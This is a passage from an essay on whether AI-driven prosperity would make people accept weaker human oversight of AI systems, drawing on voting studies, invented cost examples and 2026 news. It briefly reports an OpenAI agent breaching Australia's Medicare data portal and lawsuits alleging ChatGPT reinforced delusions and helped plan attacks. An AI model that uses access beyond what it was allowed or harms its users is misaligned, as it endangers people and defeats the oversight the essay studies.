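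The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Carothers and Hartnett compare most countries' inequality with that of neighbouring countries, and a country can resemble its neighbours but still be very unequal by world standards. Inequality can also be high while it is falling. Economic failure probably raises the risk of backsliding without being necessary for it. In that case, AI abundance would lower the risk somewhat if households shared in the gains, but could raise it if most of them went to a few owners.

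When prosperity makes people loyal to a government, part of that loyalty may be fear of losing the prosperity. *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances* describes an experiment in Turkey about a constitutional referendum to expand the president's powers. The researchers gave voters different impressions of who would win the first presidential election afterwards. Voters on both sides changed their minds about the new powers when their own side seemed more or less likely to win. The shifts were larger among those who worried about how well others would manage the economy after the incumbent left. The researchers varied each side's apparent chances of winning, not how worried voters were, so worried voters may have differed from the rest in other ways.

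Fear of this kind could protect AI systems even after people stopped feeling grateful for them. A family that distrusts the tax agency's system might still vote to keep it if it doubted that officials could collect taxes and send the monthly payment without it. This family would be more like the worried Turkish voters than the respondents tempted by a higher income, and a fall in the payment might make it more cautious instead of more rebellious.

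### From countries to AI systems

None of these experiments asked about AI, and they are the weakest guide to it where they give people the most choice. A conjoint experiment varies prosperity and democracy independently, so a respondent may see a society that has both. Prosperity did not reduce the penalty for weaker democracy, but this is encouraging mainly because voters can switch to a rival who offers the same benefits with better safeguards. If strict oversight makes AI services slower and more expensive, rivals may be unable to offer that, and people could choose the services even if they care about oversight as much as ever.

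How often they would do so depends on the cost of oversight, which can be roughly compared with the value of elections using the American figures. The follow-up study put average monthly income in the United States at $6,000. Free elections are worth 119 per cent of that, or about $7,100 a month ($86,000 a year). The household in the earlier example gains $8,000 a year from AI services that run under weak oversight. It would easily refuse this bargain if it valued oversight of those services as highly as elections, but would accept if it valued oversight at less than about a tenth as much.

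The experiments suggest that people value courts and accountability less than elections, but not whether they value them half as much or a twentieth as much. That probably depends on the AI system. A family might insist on human control over a system that can stop its income but hardly care who supervises one that recommends films. If checks cost only $1,000 a year, as in the audit law example, the household would keep them even if it valued them a fiftieth as much as elections.

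Respondents also read a plain statement that a society had no free elections or that a candidate had broken a democratic rule. People who are losing oversight of AI may never see an equivalent statement, so those who would refuse in a survey to trade oversight for prosperity might still go along with that trade for years.

The stakes in the experiments were also imaginary. Participants gave up nothing by preferring a poor democracy, and real families with bills to pay might accept weaker democracy for a smaller material gain. The candidate experiments could instead overstate tolerance, because a voter may support a rule-breaker in the belief that the courts will stop any serious damage. That belief is reasonable while the courts still work. People could similarly believe that someone must be checking AI, and be reassured by that belief long after it had stopped being true.

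People would demand more in return for giving up elections than for giving up any other part of democracy. A government that wanted to keep its citizens content would therefore have little reason to cancel elections, but it could let audits lapse.

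## Whether it matters that there is no one to blame

A government that lets audits lapse can lose an election over it. Hungarians who objected to what had happened to their courts and media knew to blame Viktor Orbán, and in April 2026 they voted him out. Oversight of the household's medical chatbot could disappear without any one leader to blame. A hospital might stop having a doctor reread the advice, an insurer might accept it without a second opinion, and thousands of other firms, agencies and users might separately make similar small decisions.

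If there is no one to blame, people may have nobody to be angry with, which could make them more tolerant of lost oversight. But they also have no leader to be loyal to, which could make them less tolerant, because much of the tolerance elected leaders enjoy comes from voters who excuse their own side.

### Why blame could be harder

Political scientists use the term clarity of responsibility for how easily voters can tell who produced a result. Early comparisons between countries found that growth, inflation and unemployment had only weak and inconsistent effects on elections. Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, suspected that politics explained the inconsistency. Voters can credit or blame a party for the economy if it holds every ministry and a majority in parliament, but this is harder when five parties share the cabinet and their opponents control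 the upper house, because each can blame the others. Across 102 elections in 19 industrialised democracies, Powell and Whitten found that clarity of responsibility was essential to understanding how the economy affected the vote.

A constitution that divides power between institutions can blur responsibility, and so can a divided government. Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013), in *Clarity of responsibility*, compared the two using surveys from 27 European countries. Voters' ability to hold governments to account for the economy and public services depended mainly on whether the government was identifiable and cohesive. The constitutional division of power had no direct effect. For AI, this suggests that a long chain of suppliers might matter less than whether anyone appears to be in charge. A minister who had publicly taken responsibility for the tax agency's system could attract blame for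 its mistakes even if forty companies had helped to build it.

Clarity of responsibility may matter less than these studies imply. In *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017) found some signs that the economy influenced votes more where responsibility was clear. But when they pooled a large number of elections, neither formal rules nor the distribution of power significantly changed the effect of growth on votes. All this research is also only loosely comparable to the case of AI, because even when a coalition blurs responsibility, its parties are still named on the ballot.

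The European Union (EU) is a closer parallel. Its citizens elect a parliament, but they have no identifiable European government to reward or punish. Hobolt and Tilley (2014), in *Blaming Europe?*, found that people who hold the EU responsible for poor performance lose trust in the EU as a whole. They warn that each failure, such as the eurozone crisis, can become a crisis of confidence in the entire system. People who can't tell who is responsible for bad AI decisions might similarly come to distrust AI in general, or any government that uses it. They would be discontented but still subject to those decisions, with no more control than before.

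### Clear violations

Even people who know whom to blame have to act together to defend their rights. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what others will do.

An invented example shows how this works. A government violates the rights of pensioners, and workers know that it could do the same to them next. It will back down if both groups protest, but it can defeat either group alone. Protesting costs a group 1 and winning is worth 3, so a group gains from joining only if

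3 × (chance that the other group joins) > 1,

which means a chance of more than one in three. If the government has cancelled an election, each group knows that the other has seen it, and may put the chance at 90 per cent. If the government has trimmed the powers of an audit office, each group may doubt that the other has noticed or minds, and put the chance at 20 per cent. Both groups then stay at home, even if both are angry. The rural Hungarians who hid their opinions until they saw how many others shared them were in much the same position.

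Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency*, draw two conditions from Weingast's argument. Citizens must agree that a principle is important enough that breaking it is a fundamental breach, and they must agree that someone has broken it. Even people the violation doesn't hurt must recognise it. In surveys between 2017 and 2018, Americans came much closer to meeting the first condition than the second. For example, 83 per cent of the public rated constitutional limits on the executive as important or essential to democracy, but Trump's supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the country was living up to its principles, and the gap was growing.

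Checks on AI might not meet even the first condition. Kaftan and Gessler (2024), in *The Democracy I Like*, tested how Germans and Poles reacted to plans that would weaken various institutions. People opposed the plans more if they thought the institution was important for democracy, whether or not political theorists would agree. Most Europeans have known all their lives that elections matter, but few people have a settled view on how often someone should audit a tax agency's software. A family whose own tax assessments are always right also has little reason to notice that its neighbours can no longer appeal theirs.

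Kaftan and Gessler also found that in Poland, where a government had been weakening democratic institutions for years, people dissatisfied with how democracy worked were the most willing to punish undemocratic actions. If abundance made people more satisfied with how their country was run, it could shrink the group most likely to object. That effect is far from certain, because satisfaction made no difference in Germany, research in Finland found that dissatisfied people were more tolerant of backsliding, and none of these studies was about satisfaction with income.

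### Benefits from a source people don't see

People can also fail to see who is helping them. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler uses the term "submerged state" for benefits that a government delivers through the tax code or private organisations. *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?* (Mettler and Koch, 2012) analysed a survey that first asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme. Some 57 per cent said they never had. When the survey later asked about 21 specific programmes, 96 per cent of those who had said no reported using at least one.

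Direct programmes send people a cheque or provide a service, while submerged ones reduce their tax bill or the price they pay a company. Mettler and Koch found that using direct programmes, but not submerged ones, made people aware of the government's role. Good Authority, a political science website, published figures showing that 60 per cent of people who had claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest said they had never used a government social programme, compared with about 25 per cent of those who had received food stamps.

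Hidden delivery can't be the whole explanation, because 44 per cent of people who had received Social Security retirement or survivors' benefits gave the same answer, and the government pays those benefits directly. Mettler and Koch suggest that some people associate the phrase "government social program" with welfare for the undeserving, or see their own benefits as earned.

Mettler and Koch draw on earlier work arguing that a policy provokes a public response only if people notice an outcome and can trace it to something the government did. The same conditions probably apply to harm from AI. A patient will notice when an insurer refuses to pay for an operation, but will find it much harder to trace the refusal to a contract that removed a human reviewer two years earlier.

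The same obscurity reduces gratitude. Hamel, in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, compared two American job programmes from the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly, while the Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers. The Works Progress Administration won votes for the Democrats, who had created both programmes, but the Public Works Administration had no discernible effect on voting.

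Cheap AI services may therefore earn a government little loyalty, even if its lax rules helped make them cheap. A monthly payment with the government's name on it would be more like a job with the Works Progress Administration. People know which chatbot they use, but they may never learn which company's model their hospital or tax agency relies on, in which case they can't feel grateful to that company or angry with it.

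### Excusing one's own side

Loyalty has protected many elected leaders from punishment. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, had 1,691 Americans make 16 choices between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. In some pairs, one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. This reduced the candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. Among the combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the loss was only 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to switch from their own party's candidate to the other party's over an undemocratic position.

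The vast majority of respondents had correctly identified such positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain these results. Respondents also punished candidates more for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for violating democratic principles.

Graham and Svolik's model shows why the distance between parties matters. As in Luo and Przeworski's model, policies lie on a line and voters prefer those closest to their own. The weight that voters put on policy is a, and an undemocratic position costs a candidate a fixed amount of every voter's support, d. If the candidates' policies are a distance g apart, the undemocratic candidate loses the voters on his own side who lie within

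d / (2 × a × g)

of the midpoint between the two. Suppose that voters are spread evenly along a line of length 1, the candidates stand at equal distances from its centre, and d / a is 0.08. If the candidates are 0.2 apart, the undemocratic one loses 20 per cent of all voters. If they are 0.8 apart, he loses only 5 per cent. Voters care about democracy equally in both cases, but in the second they would have to accept policies they strongly dislike in order to defend it.

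A real election followed a similar pattern. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for the US House, one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day, after the news had broken. Voters punished the assault by crossing party lines only in politically moderate precincts.

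People who object to unchecked AI don't yet face much of this conflict. Someone who wants auditors to inspect the tax agency's system doesn't have to accept a rival party's views on immigration to get that inspection. In the model, g would be close to zero, and even a weak attachment to oversight could decide the vote. This would change if the parties took opposite sides on AI, because voters who wanted more oversight might then have to give up other things they cared about.

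In *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, Bor and Mazepus (2026) studied party loyalty using mock news articles. In the United States, 3,008 people read about a law that let a state official intervene in elections and order new ones. In Poland, 2,000 people read about a plan for political control of public television. Each article included criticism from opponents, as a real one probably would. Bor and Mazepus varied which party was responsible and how it justified itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, Americans' support was 0.10 higher when their own party had passed the law. Poles' support was 0.20 higher when the plan came from the party they liked most instead of the one they liked least.

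The justifications had much less effect. Some respondents read that the party had a mandate from the majority, and others read that the opposing party threatened democracy. Neither claim significantly changed Americans' support. In Poland, where Bor and Mazepus made inattentive respondents reread the article, the claim about a threat raised support by 0.04. If people treat AI companies the same way, reassuring statements may gain the companies little support, at least when someone is there to dispute those statements.

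Just after reading the article, only 56 per cent of American respondents could correctly say which party had passed the law. Among attentive readers, the bias towards their own party was 0.27 instead of 0.10. Attentive readers may also differ from others in other ways, but the gap makes sense because people can hardly excuse their own party if they don't know that it acted.

So AI systems would lack an important source of protection if they took over gradually and no party was responsible. But that alone wouldn't make people resist. In the American experiment, average support for the other party's law was only slightly below the midpoint of the scale, which stood for neither supporting nor opposing it. Without party loyalty, many people may not have a strong opinion.

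### Companies with names

AI is less anonymous than the comparison with Orbán suggests. A small number of companies make the leading models, and many people know these companies' names. There could even be an aggrandizer, either a company or a political leader. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, argue that AI agents could give a handful of firms unprecedented leverage over the state. They also warn that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders sidestep the human officials who now check their power. Voters would then again have someone to blame or, for some of them, to excuse.

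Three cases from 2026 give some idea of which harms attract blame. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The complaints also concern AI agents that hack computers (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026).

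The eight states' lawsuits over ChatGPT have a well-known defendant, OpenAI, and identifiable victims, many of them children. The states could also use consumer protection law, which had already been used to win $942 million from Meta. By contrast, a hospital that gradually stops having doctors check a chatbot's advice may have no identifiable victim for years and may break no law. The main allegations in the lawsuits are about what ChatGPT did to its users, not whether the public can still control the systems it depends on. Still, blame for a particular harm can lead to some oversight. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order safeguards as well as financial penalties.

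Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and eight is far fewer than the 42 who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Other states may be waiting to see how these cases go. But if lawsuits against AI companies came to look like one party's project, supporters of the other party might start making excuses for the companies.

In Australia, an incident provoked anger even though it did little damage. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). People did not have to estimate a risk or interpret a trend to see that the breach was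 wrong, and so was the three-month delay before the government learned of it.

Suppose that Medicare had instead hired the same agent to process claims and had gradually stopped checking its decisions. The agent would have handled far more data and affected far more patients, but the prime minister would have had no breach to condemn. He would also have been less inclined to condemn the arrangement, since his own government would have signed the contract.

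People do sometimes blame a company for a danger that builds up slowly. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", saying it was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned against. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. The center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

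The organisers could point to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. People can agree more easily that a company has broken a promise than that it is taking too much risk, as Weingast's argument would lead us to expect. But a thousand signers are a tiny part of the public, and criticism of one company puts little pressure on its rivals. Most hospitals and tax agencies have never promised to keep humans in control, so nobody can accuse them of breaking such a promise.

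### Incidents and slow delegation

Before a loss of oversight provokes objections, people must notice it and know whom to blame, and they must not excuse whoever is responsible. A crude way to combine these conditions is to multiply them:

share who object = share who notice and can assign blame × share of those who don't excuse it.

The figures here are invented:

| Event | Notice and can assign blame | Of these, excuse it | Object |
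|---|---|---|---|
| A popular president dismisses a judge | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| A company's AI agent breaks into a health database | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Hospitals gradually stop checking a chatbot's advice | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |

For visible incidents, the public's lack of loyalty to AI companies probably matters more than the difficulty of assigning blame. When an AI company causes a scandal, people can identify it and no political party defends it, so it may get less forgiveness than an elected leader would. The American lawsuits and the Australian response fit this, although both came from officials, who may have their own reasons for criticising a large foreign or out-of-state company.

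The difficulty of assigning blame matters more for slow delegation. Even if nobody in the last row excused the hospitals, only 5 per cent of people could object. The share who make excuses could also grow without any party's help, because a family that depends on the chatbot has its own reasons not to want trouble for the hospital that provides it.

The public might object more to slow delegation if a law turned it into a series of visible events. Carey and colleagues quote the political scientist James Fearon, who points out that citizens may disagree about how well a government performs but can all see whether it holds elections on schedule. A law could similarly require every hospital and tax agency to work without its AI system on a fixed day each year and publish the results. If the day passed without a test, people would know something was wrong even if they didn't understand the system,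 and they would know which official to ask.

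## Whether benefits without strings can buy anything

Ruling parties that rely on patronage threaten to take benefits away, as some of Hungary's public-works employees found, but the hospital that provides a family's medical chatbot doesn't. If benefits buy loyalty only when somebody can take them away, a cheap chatbot or a payment to everyone may buy very little of it.

### How a patron's threat works

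The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico from 1929 to 2000 and held elections throughout. *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), by the political scientist Beatriz Magaloni, explains why many people kept voting for the party even when they were unhappy with its rule. The PRI controlled public money for services such as roads, drinking water and farm credit. It spent this money on its supporters, and people who switched to the opposition could expect to lose their share.

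The threat worked because the PRI could aim its spending at particular people and towns. It couldn't have punished anyone by withdrawing something the whole country received. The party could also find out how people voted. Local organisers knew their neighbours, and even where individual ballots were secret, the party could see from the results which towns had elected an opposition mayor. Voters also expected the PRI to stay in power long enough to carry out the threat.

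An invented example shows why monitoring matters. A farming family receives $600 a year through the party and thinks an opposition government would be worth $200 a year to it. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the party will notice a disloyal vote and cut the family off, voting for the opposition costs the family $300 on average, so it stays loyal. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is only $30, so the family votes for the opposition even though the benefit is still $600.

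In Magaloni's account, the party's threat to withdraw benefits had most force among the poor, because wealthier voters could do without them. This suggests that AI abundance would weaken a patron who controlled a small part of people's income but strengthen one who controlled most of it, as a government might if wages disappeared and everyone lived on its monthly payment.

A cheaper AI service carries no such threat today. A company that sells tax advice charges supporters and opponents of a new AI law the same price. It could probably distinguish them more easily than the PRI's organisers could, since people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. But it would gain almost nothing by punishing one customer for one vote.

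### Support without a threat

Governments may still win support with benefits that they don't threaten to withdraw. Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito (2011) tested this in *Government Transfers and Political Support*, using PANES, an emergency programme that Uruguay ran from 2005 to 2007. A left-wing coalition that had just won national office for the first time paid poor households about $56 a month, whatever their politics.

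The government decided who qualified by using household characteristics, such as housing and the number of people, to calculate a poverty score. Households just poor enough to qualify were almost identical to those that narrowly missed out, so a large difference in their political views would have to come from the payments. Manacorda and colleagues found that households receiving the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one.

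The difference was still there soon after the payments ended, when the government had nothing left to withhold. Manacorda and colleagues think poor voters had learned that the new government was willing to spend money on people like them. If they are right, the payments won support by giving voters information, and fear of losing the money played little part.

*Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?* (Imai, King and Velasco Rivera, 2020) examined two large Mexican programmes and reached a different result. One was Seguro Popular, which offered health insurance to people without cover. Researchers had grouped local health areas into 74 matched pairs, with about 118,000 households across seven states, and randomly chosen one area in each pair to receive the scheme's support early. Voters in the areas with early support were no more likely to back the governing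 party than voters in the others.

The other programme, Progresa, paid poor mothers whose children went to school and attended health checks. The PRI government introduced it in 1997, starting with randomly chosen villages. The political scientist Ana De La O had found that villages enrolled early gave the PRI more votes in the 2000 presidential election, which the party lost after seven decades in power. When Imai and colleagues corrected errors in the data and improved the statistical methods, the effect disappeared.

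The results conflict less than they seem to. Uruguay's programme was new and belonged to one party, and voters learned something about that party's priorities from it. In Mexico, the governing parties could not choose who benefited from the programmes Imai and colleagues studied, and the other major parties had also supported those programmes. Mexican voters therefore had little reason to thank the government for a benefit that its rivals would also have paid.

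The studies also measured support differently. People in Uruguay told interviewers which government they preferred, while Imai and colleagues used official election results. It is easy to say something kind to an interviewer about a government that has helped you. Comparisons between recipients and non-recipients can also miss a programme's effect if it makes everyone think better of the government, including people still waiting to join, because the two groups will then vote alike.

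A monthly AI payment might therefore win a lot of support for the party that introduced it, and much less once every party had promised to keep it. But none of these studies tested whether recipients would accept weaker courts or fewer audits in return.

### A price that nobody sets

Benefits can also depend on weak oversight without anyone making a threat, because people who insist on checks have to bear their cost. Whether a check is worth keeping depends on how large that cost is. Suppose the household gains $8,000 a year from AI services, and weak oversight exposes it to an expected loss of $5,000 a year, which is a 1 per cent chance of losing $500,000. The earlier version of this example assumed that strict checks would cost the household its entire gain. Here they cost some share of the gain, c, and remove the whole risk. The household should keep them if

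c × $8,000 < $5,000, or equivalently c < 62.5%.

| Cost of oversight | In dollars | Left with oversight | Left without it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $7,600 | $3,000 | Keep oversight |
| 25% | $2,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | Keep oversight |
| 62.5% | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | No difference |
| 80% | $6,400 | $1,600 | $3,000 | Give it up |

At 5 per cent, the household pays $400 for oversight and avoids an expected loss of $5,000, which leaves it $4,600 better off. Oversight would still be worth having even if it used up half of what the household gained from AI.

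If the checks removed only a tenth of the risk, they would be worth $500 a year, and the break-even point would fall to 6.25 per cent. A household that suspected its regulators were useless would be close to giving up the checks even if they cost 5 per cent.

It also changes if people underestimate the risk. If the household thought the yearly chance of disaster was 0.05 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would put the expected loss at $250 and conclude that spending $400 on checks was a waste of money.

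Growth could make oversight harder to defend. If the household's gain rose to $40,000 while its expected loss stayed at $5,000, the break-even point would fall from 62.5 to 12.5 per cent. Checks that cost 15 per cent of the gain would originally have been well worth it, but would then cost $6,000 to prevent a $5,000 loss. The loss would probably grow as well, since people who rely on AI for more of their income have more to lose when it fails. Whether abundance makes people less willing to pay for oversight therefore depends partly on whether the gain grows faster than the expected loss.

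This kind of price affects elections less directly than a patron's threat does. Under the PRI, a family could lose money because of how it voted. A household that votes for strict AI oversight loses nothing unless the law passes, and its single vote will almost never decide that, so it can vote for what it thinks is right at almost no personal cost. But choosing an AI service with better checks means paying more straight away, so when the household shops, it may act like those in the earlier town, which signed up for what they would have voted against.

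### What human checks cost

Researchers have measured how much work some human checks take, most usefully in medicine. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each breast-screening scan. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) compared this practice with an alternative in a trial of about 80,000 Swedish women. For half the women, software scored the scans for risk, then two radiologists read only the highest-risk scans and one radiologist read each of the rest.

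The new arrangement needed 44 per cent fewer readings than having two people read every scan. Doctors found more cancers in the group with AI (6.1 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the group without it), probably in part because the software also marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

This is a lot of extra work for a second opinion, but a radiologist still looked at every scan in both groups. The trial therefore doesn't show what it would cost to keep one human reader, or to let the public inspect and change the software. It also counted readings, which account for only part of the cost of screening.

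Those other kinds of oversight could cost much less or much more. Suppose a reviewer earning $60 an hour spends five minutes on each AI decision, which costs $5. If AI systems make 200 decisions about the household each year, reviewing all of them costs $1,000, or 12.5 per cent of the household's gain. Reviewing a random tenth costs $100. A $50 million audit of the whole system would cost $5 per household if ten million households shared the bill.

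If the number of decisions rises to 2,000 a year, reviewing every one costs $10,000, more than the household gains from AI. As AI does more, the cost of a good audit need not rise nearly as fast as the cost of reviewing every decision. A legislature that equates oversight with a human signing off on each decision could therefore persuade people that they can't afford any oversight, even though cheaper kinds are available.

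Audits and samples are good at catching common errors, but checking a random tenth of decisions will usually miss a fault that affects one case in a million. People would also need the power to act on what the auditors found, and none of these figures includes the cost of replacing a system that millions depend on.

### Who could take the benefits away

Even if a benefit comes with no political conditions, whoever controls it could add them later. Who controls it depends on how people receive the gains from AI.

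| Benefit | Who could withdraw it | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI services | The company, by raising prices or closing accounts | Rival services that are easy to switch to |
| Higher wages | The employer, by cutting pay or automating the job | The need for workers, unions, employment law |
| Monthly transfers | The government, for everyone or for selected people | Elections, courts, a law that pays everyone equally |
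| Shares in a public fund | The legislature or the fund's managers, or the companies if they pay no dividends | Voters' control of the government, and the fund's votes as a shareholder |
| Shares that people own | The companies, by paying no dividends, or the government, by taxing or seizing them | Property law and shareholders' votes |
| Shares of computing power | The company that runs the computers | The contract, and regulators who enforce it |

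Wages are the most familiar protection, because an employer who needs workers has to keep paying them. The other benefits matter most if AI removes that need, and politicians and AI companies proposed several in 2026.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such proposals by how much control people would get over the machines and companies that produce the income. In the paper, AGI means AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. Philanthropy, where the owners of the robots choose to be generous, gives people the least control. Next is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Recipients can still vote for politicians who tax and regulate AI companies, but they have no claim on the companies themselves.

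A sovereign wealth fund gives people somewhat more control, because the state can vote the shares it owns on their behalf. The fund can also collect dividends from a company that has moved abroad. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares directly and no longer depend on the state to pass on the income. In the most extreme version, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that can shut down some valuable piece of equipment, so that people could withhold machinery as strikers withhold labour. They accept that this sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

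They also warn that control can't be measured on a single scale. A democratic state that voted half of a company's shares might restrain it far more effectively than 300 million people who each owned a few.

#### Basic income and its conditions

AI executives have supported basic income for years. Amodei lists it with sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as options if AI causes unprecedented unemployment, but he is less certain about what would work then. Basic income would be paid according to set rules, so a government could not cut off an opponent without changing or breaking them.

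Whoever provides a benefit without strings could still cut everyone's payment. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded state fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, regardless of how they had voted. The state's supreme court upheld the veto.

A government could also attach conditions to benefits. *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That* (Santens, 2026) describes an American proposal for pilot programmes that would control how recipients spend their aid, require certain behaviour and monitor them every week. Santens campaigns for basic income and opposes the proposal, so the account may be biased, and the proposal aims to get people into work, not to win votes. But an agency that checks each recipient weekly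 and can withhold the money already has most of what the PRI needed.

Trammell and Ho suggest that basic income might last anyway. Wealthy taxpayers might keep funding it, as they fund pensions today, because each knows that the others, and the legal system they pay for, will punish anyone who stops. But Trammell and Ho think some shock could upset this arrangement, so people would understandably want a stronger guarantee.

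#### A public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund in June 2026. His bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The president would appoint, with the Senate's approval, a seven-member board to oversee the fund. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value on dividends and on needs such as housing and health care. Sanders estimated the first dividends at about $1,000 a person.

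The proposal stands out because it offers control as well as money. Sanders said voting shares would let the public prevent AI developments that harm them, and that he wanted to go further than the public wealth fund OpenAI suggested. But a board chosen by the president and the Senate would hold the votes. An aggrandizer who captured that board would gain a powerful position in every large AI company.

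The dividends would also give the public a reason to dislike oversight. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value, it would need shares worth $20,000 per person to pay each person $1,000. If strict checks cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, the dividend would fall to $900. The $100 loss is small compared with the expected loss in the household's case, but everyone would see it in their bank account, and the companies would surely mention it in their campaigns against regulation.

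There might be no dividend to protect at first. The fund could not sell its shares, so its money would have to come from dividends the companies paid. Roll Call notes that many of these companies aren't profitable, as Sanders acknowledged. In June, it also judged that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. AEI's *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026) reports that Democrats have since won control of Congress, which improves the bill's chances somewhat. President Trump has also spoken in favour of public ownership of part of the AI industry, though he hasn't endorsed giving the public half.

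Taxes on AI use could create the same conflict of interest inside government. The investment firm Bridgewater has proposed taxing companies by how much AI they use, and estimates that a 35 per cent rate could raise up to $600 billion by 2030, according to 凤凰网's *美国左右两翼第一次握手，目标直指AI巨头的股权* (2026), a Chinese survey of such plans. If oversight reduced AI use by a tenth, a government that paid its citizens from this tax would lose about a tenth of the money.

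#### What the companies offer

Anthropic announced its own fund in October. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), stockholders would be asked to commit 5 per cent of the company's shares, and the board could add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The company says the fund might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly, and that it won't use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

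This is closest to the philanthropic end of Trammell and Ho's range. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and the board would decide on the later additions. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive the money. Recipients could be grateful, but nothing in the announcement would let them vote on what Anthropic builds.

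Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as public reactions to advances in AI grew more negative (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). A few hours after the announcement, according to 凤凰网, Elon Musk said he would give every American child one share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Both offers could be generous and also good for the companies' reputations, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

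Sam Altman of OpenAI used to favour cash payments. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman said in May that fixed payments alone would no longer be enough, and that he now prefers giving people a stake in AI, through either a public fund or what he calls universal basic compute. In the version 凤凰网 describes, everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

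Altman hasn't explained what legal right people would have to their share. If it were an allowance on OpenAI's computers, people would own something productive, but OpenAI would still run it and could change what the allowance provided or forbid some uses. The company could also give better-paying customers newer models first, which would make the public's share less valuable without reducing its stated size.

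#### Selling the stake

Ownership protects people only while they keep what they own. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people, short of money and unsure what the vouchers were worth, soon sold them for cash, and a small number of buyers built up large holdings. Most people gained little lasting influence from the stake they had been given.

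Something similar to the earlier example of the town could happen with AI shares. A person with $20,000 of stock has almost no influence over a company worth trillions, but would benefit a great deal from $20,000 in cash. If most people sell for this reason, control passes to whoever buys the shares, and everyone bears the result even though each household made a sensible choice.

Trammell and Ho raise the same problem when they ask why a government shouldn't hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. One answer is that concentrated ownership could let a few very rich people dominate everyone else, and a buyer won't take that into account. Universal basic capital might therefore have to restrict the sale of shares, and Sanders's fund could not sell at all. Such rules would lower the stake's cash value but make its influence harder to buy.

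### Money and agency

These proposals are difficult to compare because some would do much more for people's incomes than for their influence. Jacobs and Imas (2026) address this in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, by evaluating eleven policies on "agency and democratic empowerment" separately from "welfare and resilience". Both work on the economics of AI at Google DeepMind.

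Rating each policy with a single score could hide the trade this household faces. Suppose one policy paid the household $3,000 a month but left the tax agency's AI system beyond anyone's control, while another paid nothing but gave an elected body the power to change the system. The two policies might get the same score. Scoring payments and oversight separately would show that the first provides no oversight.

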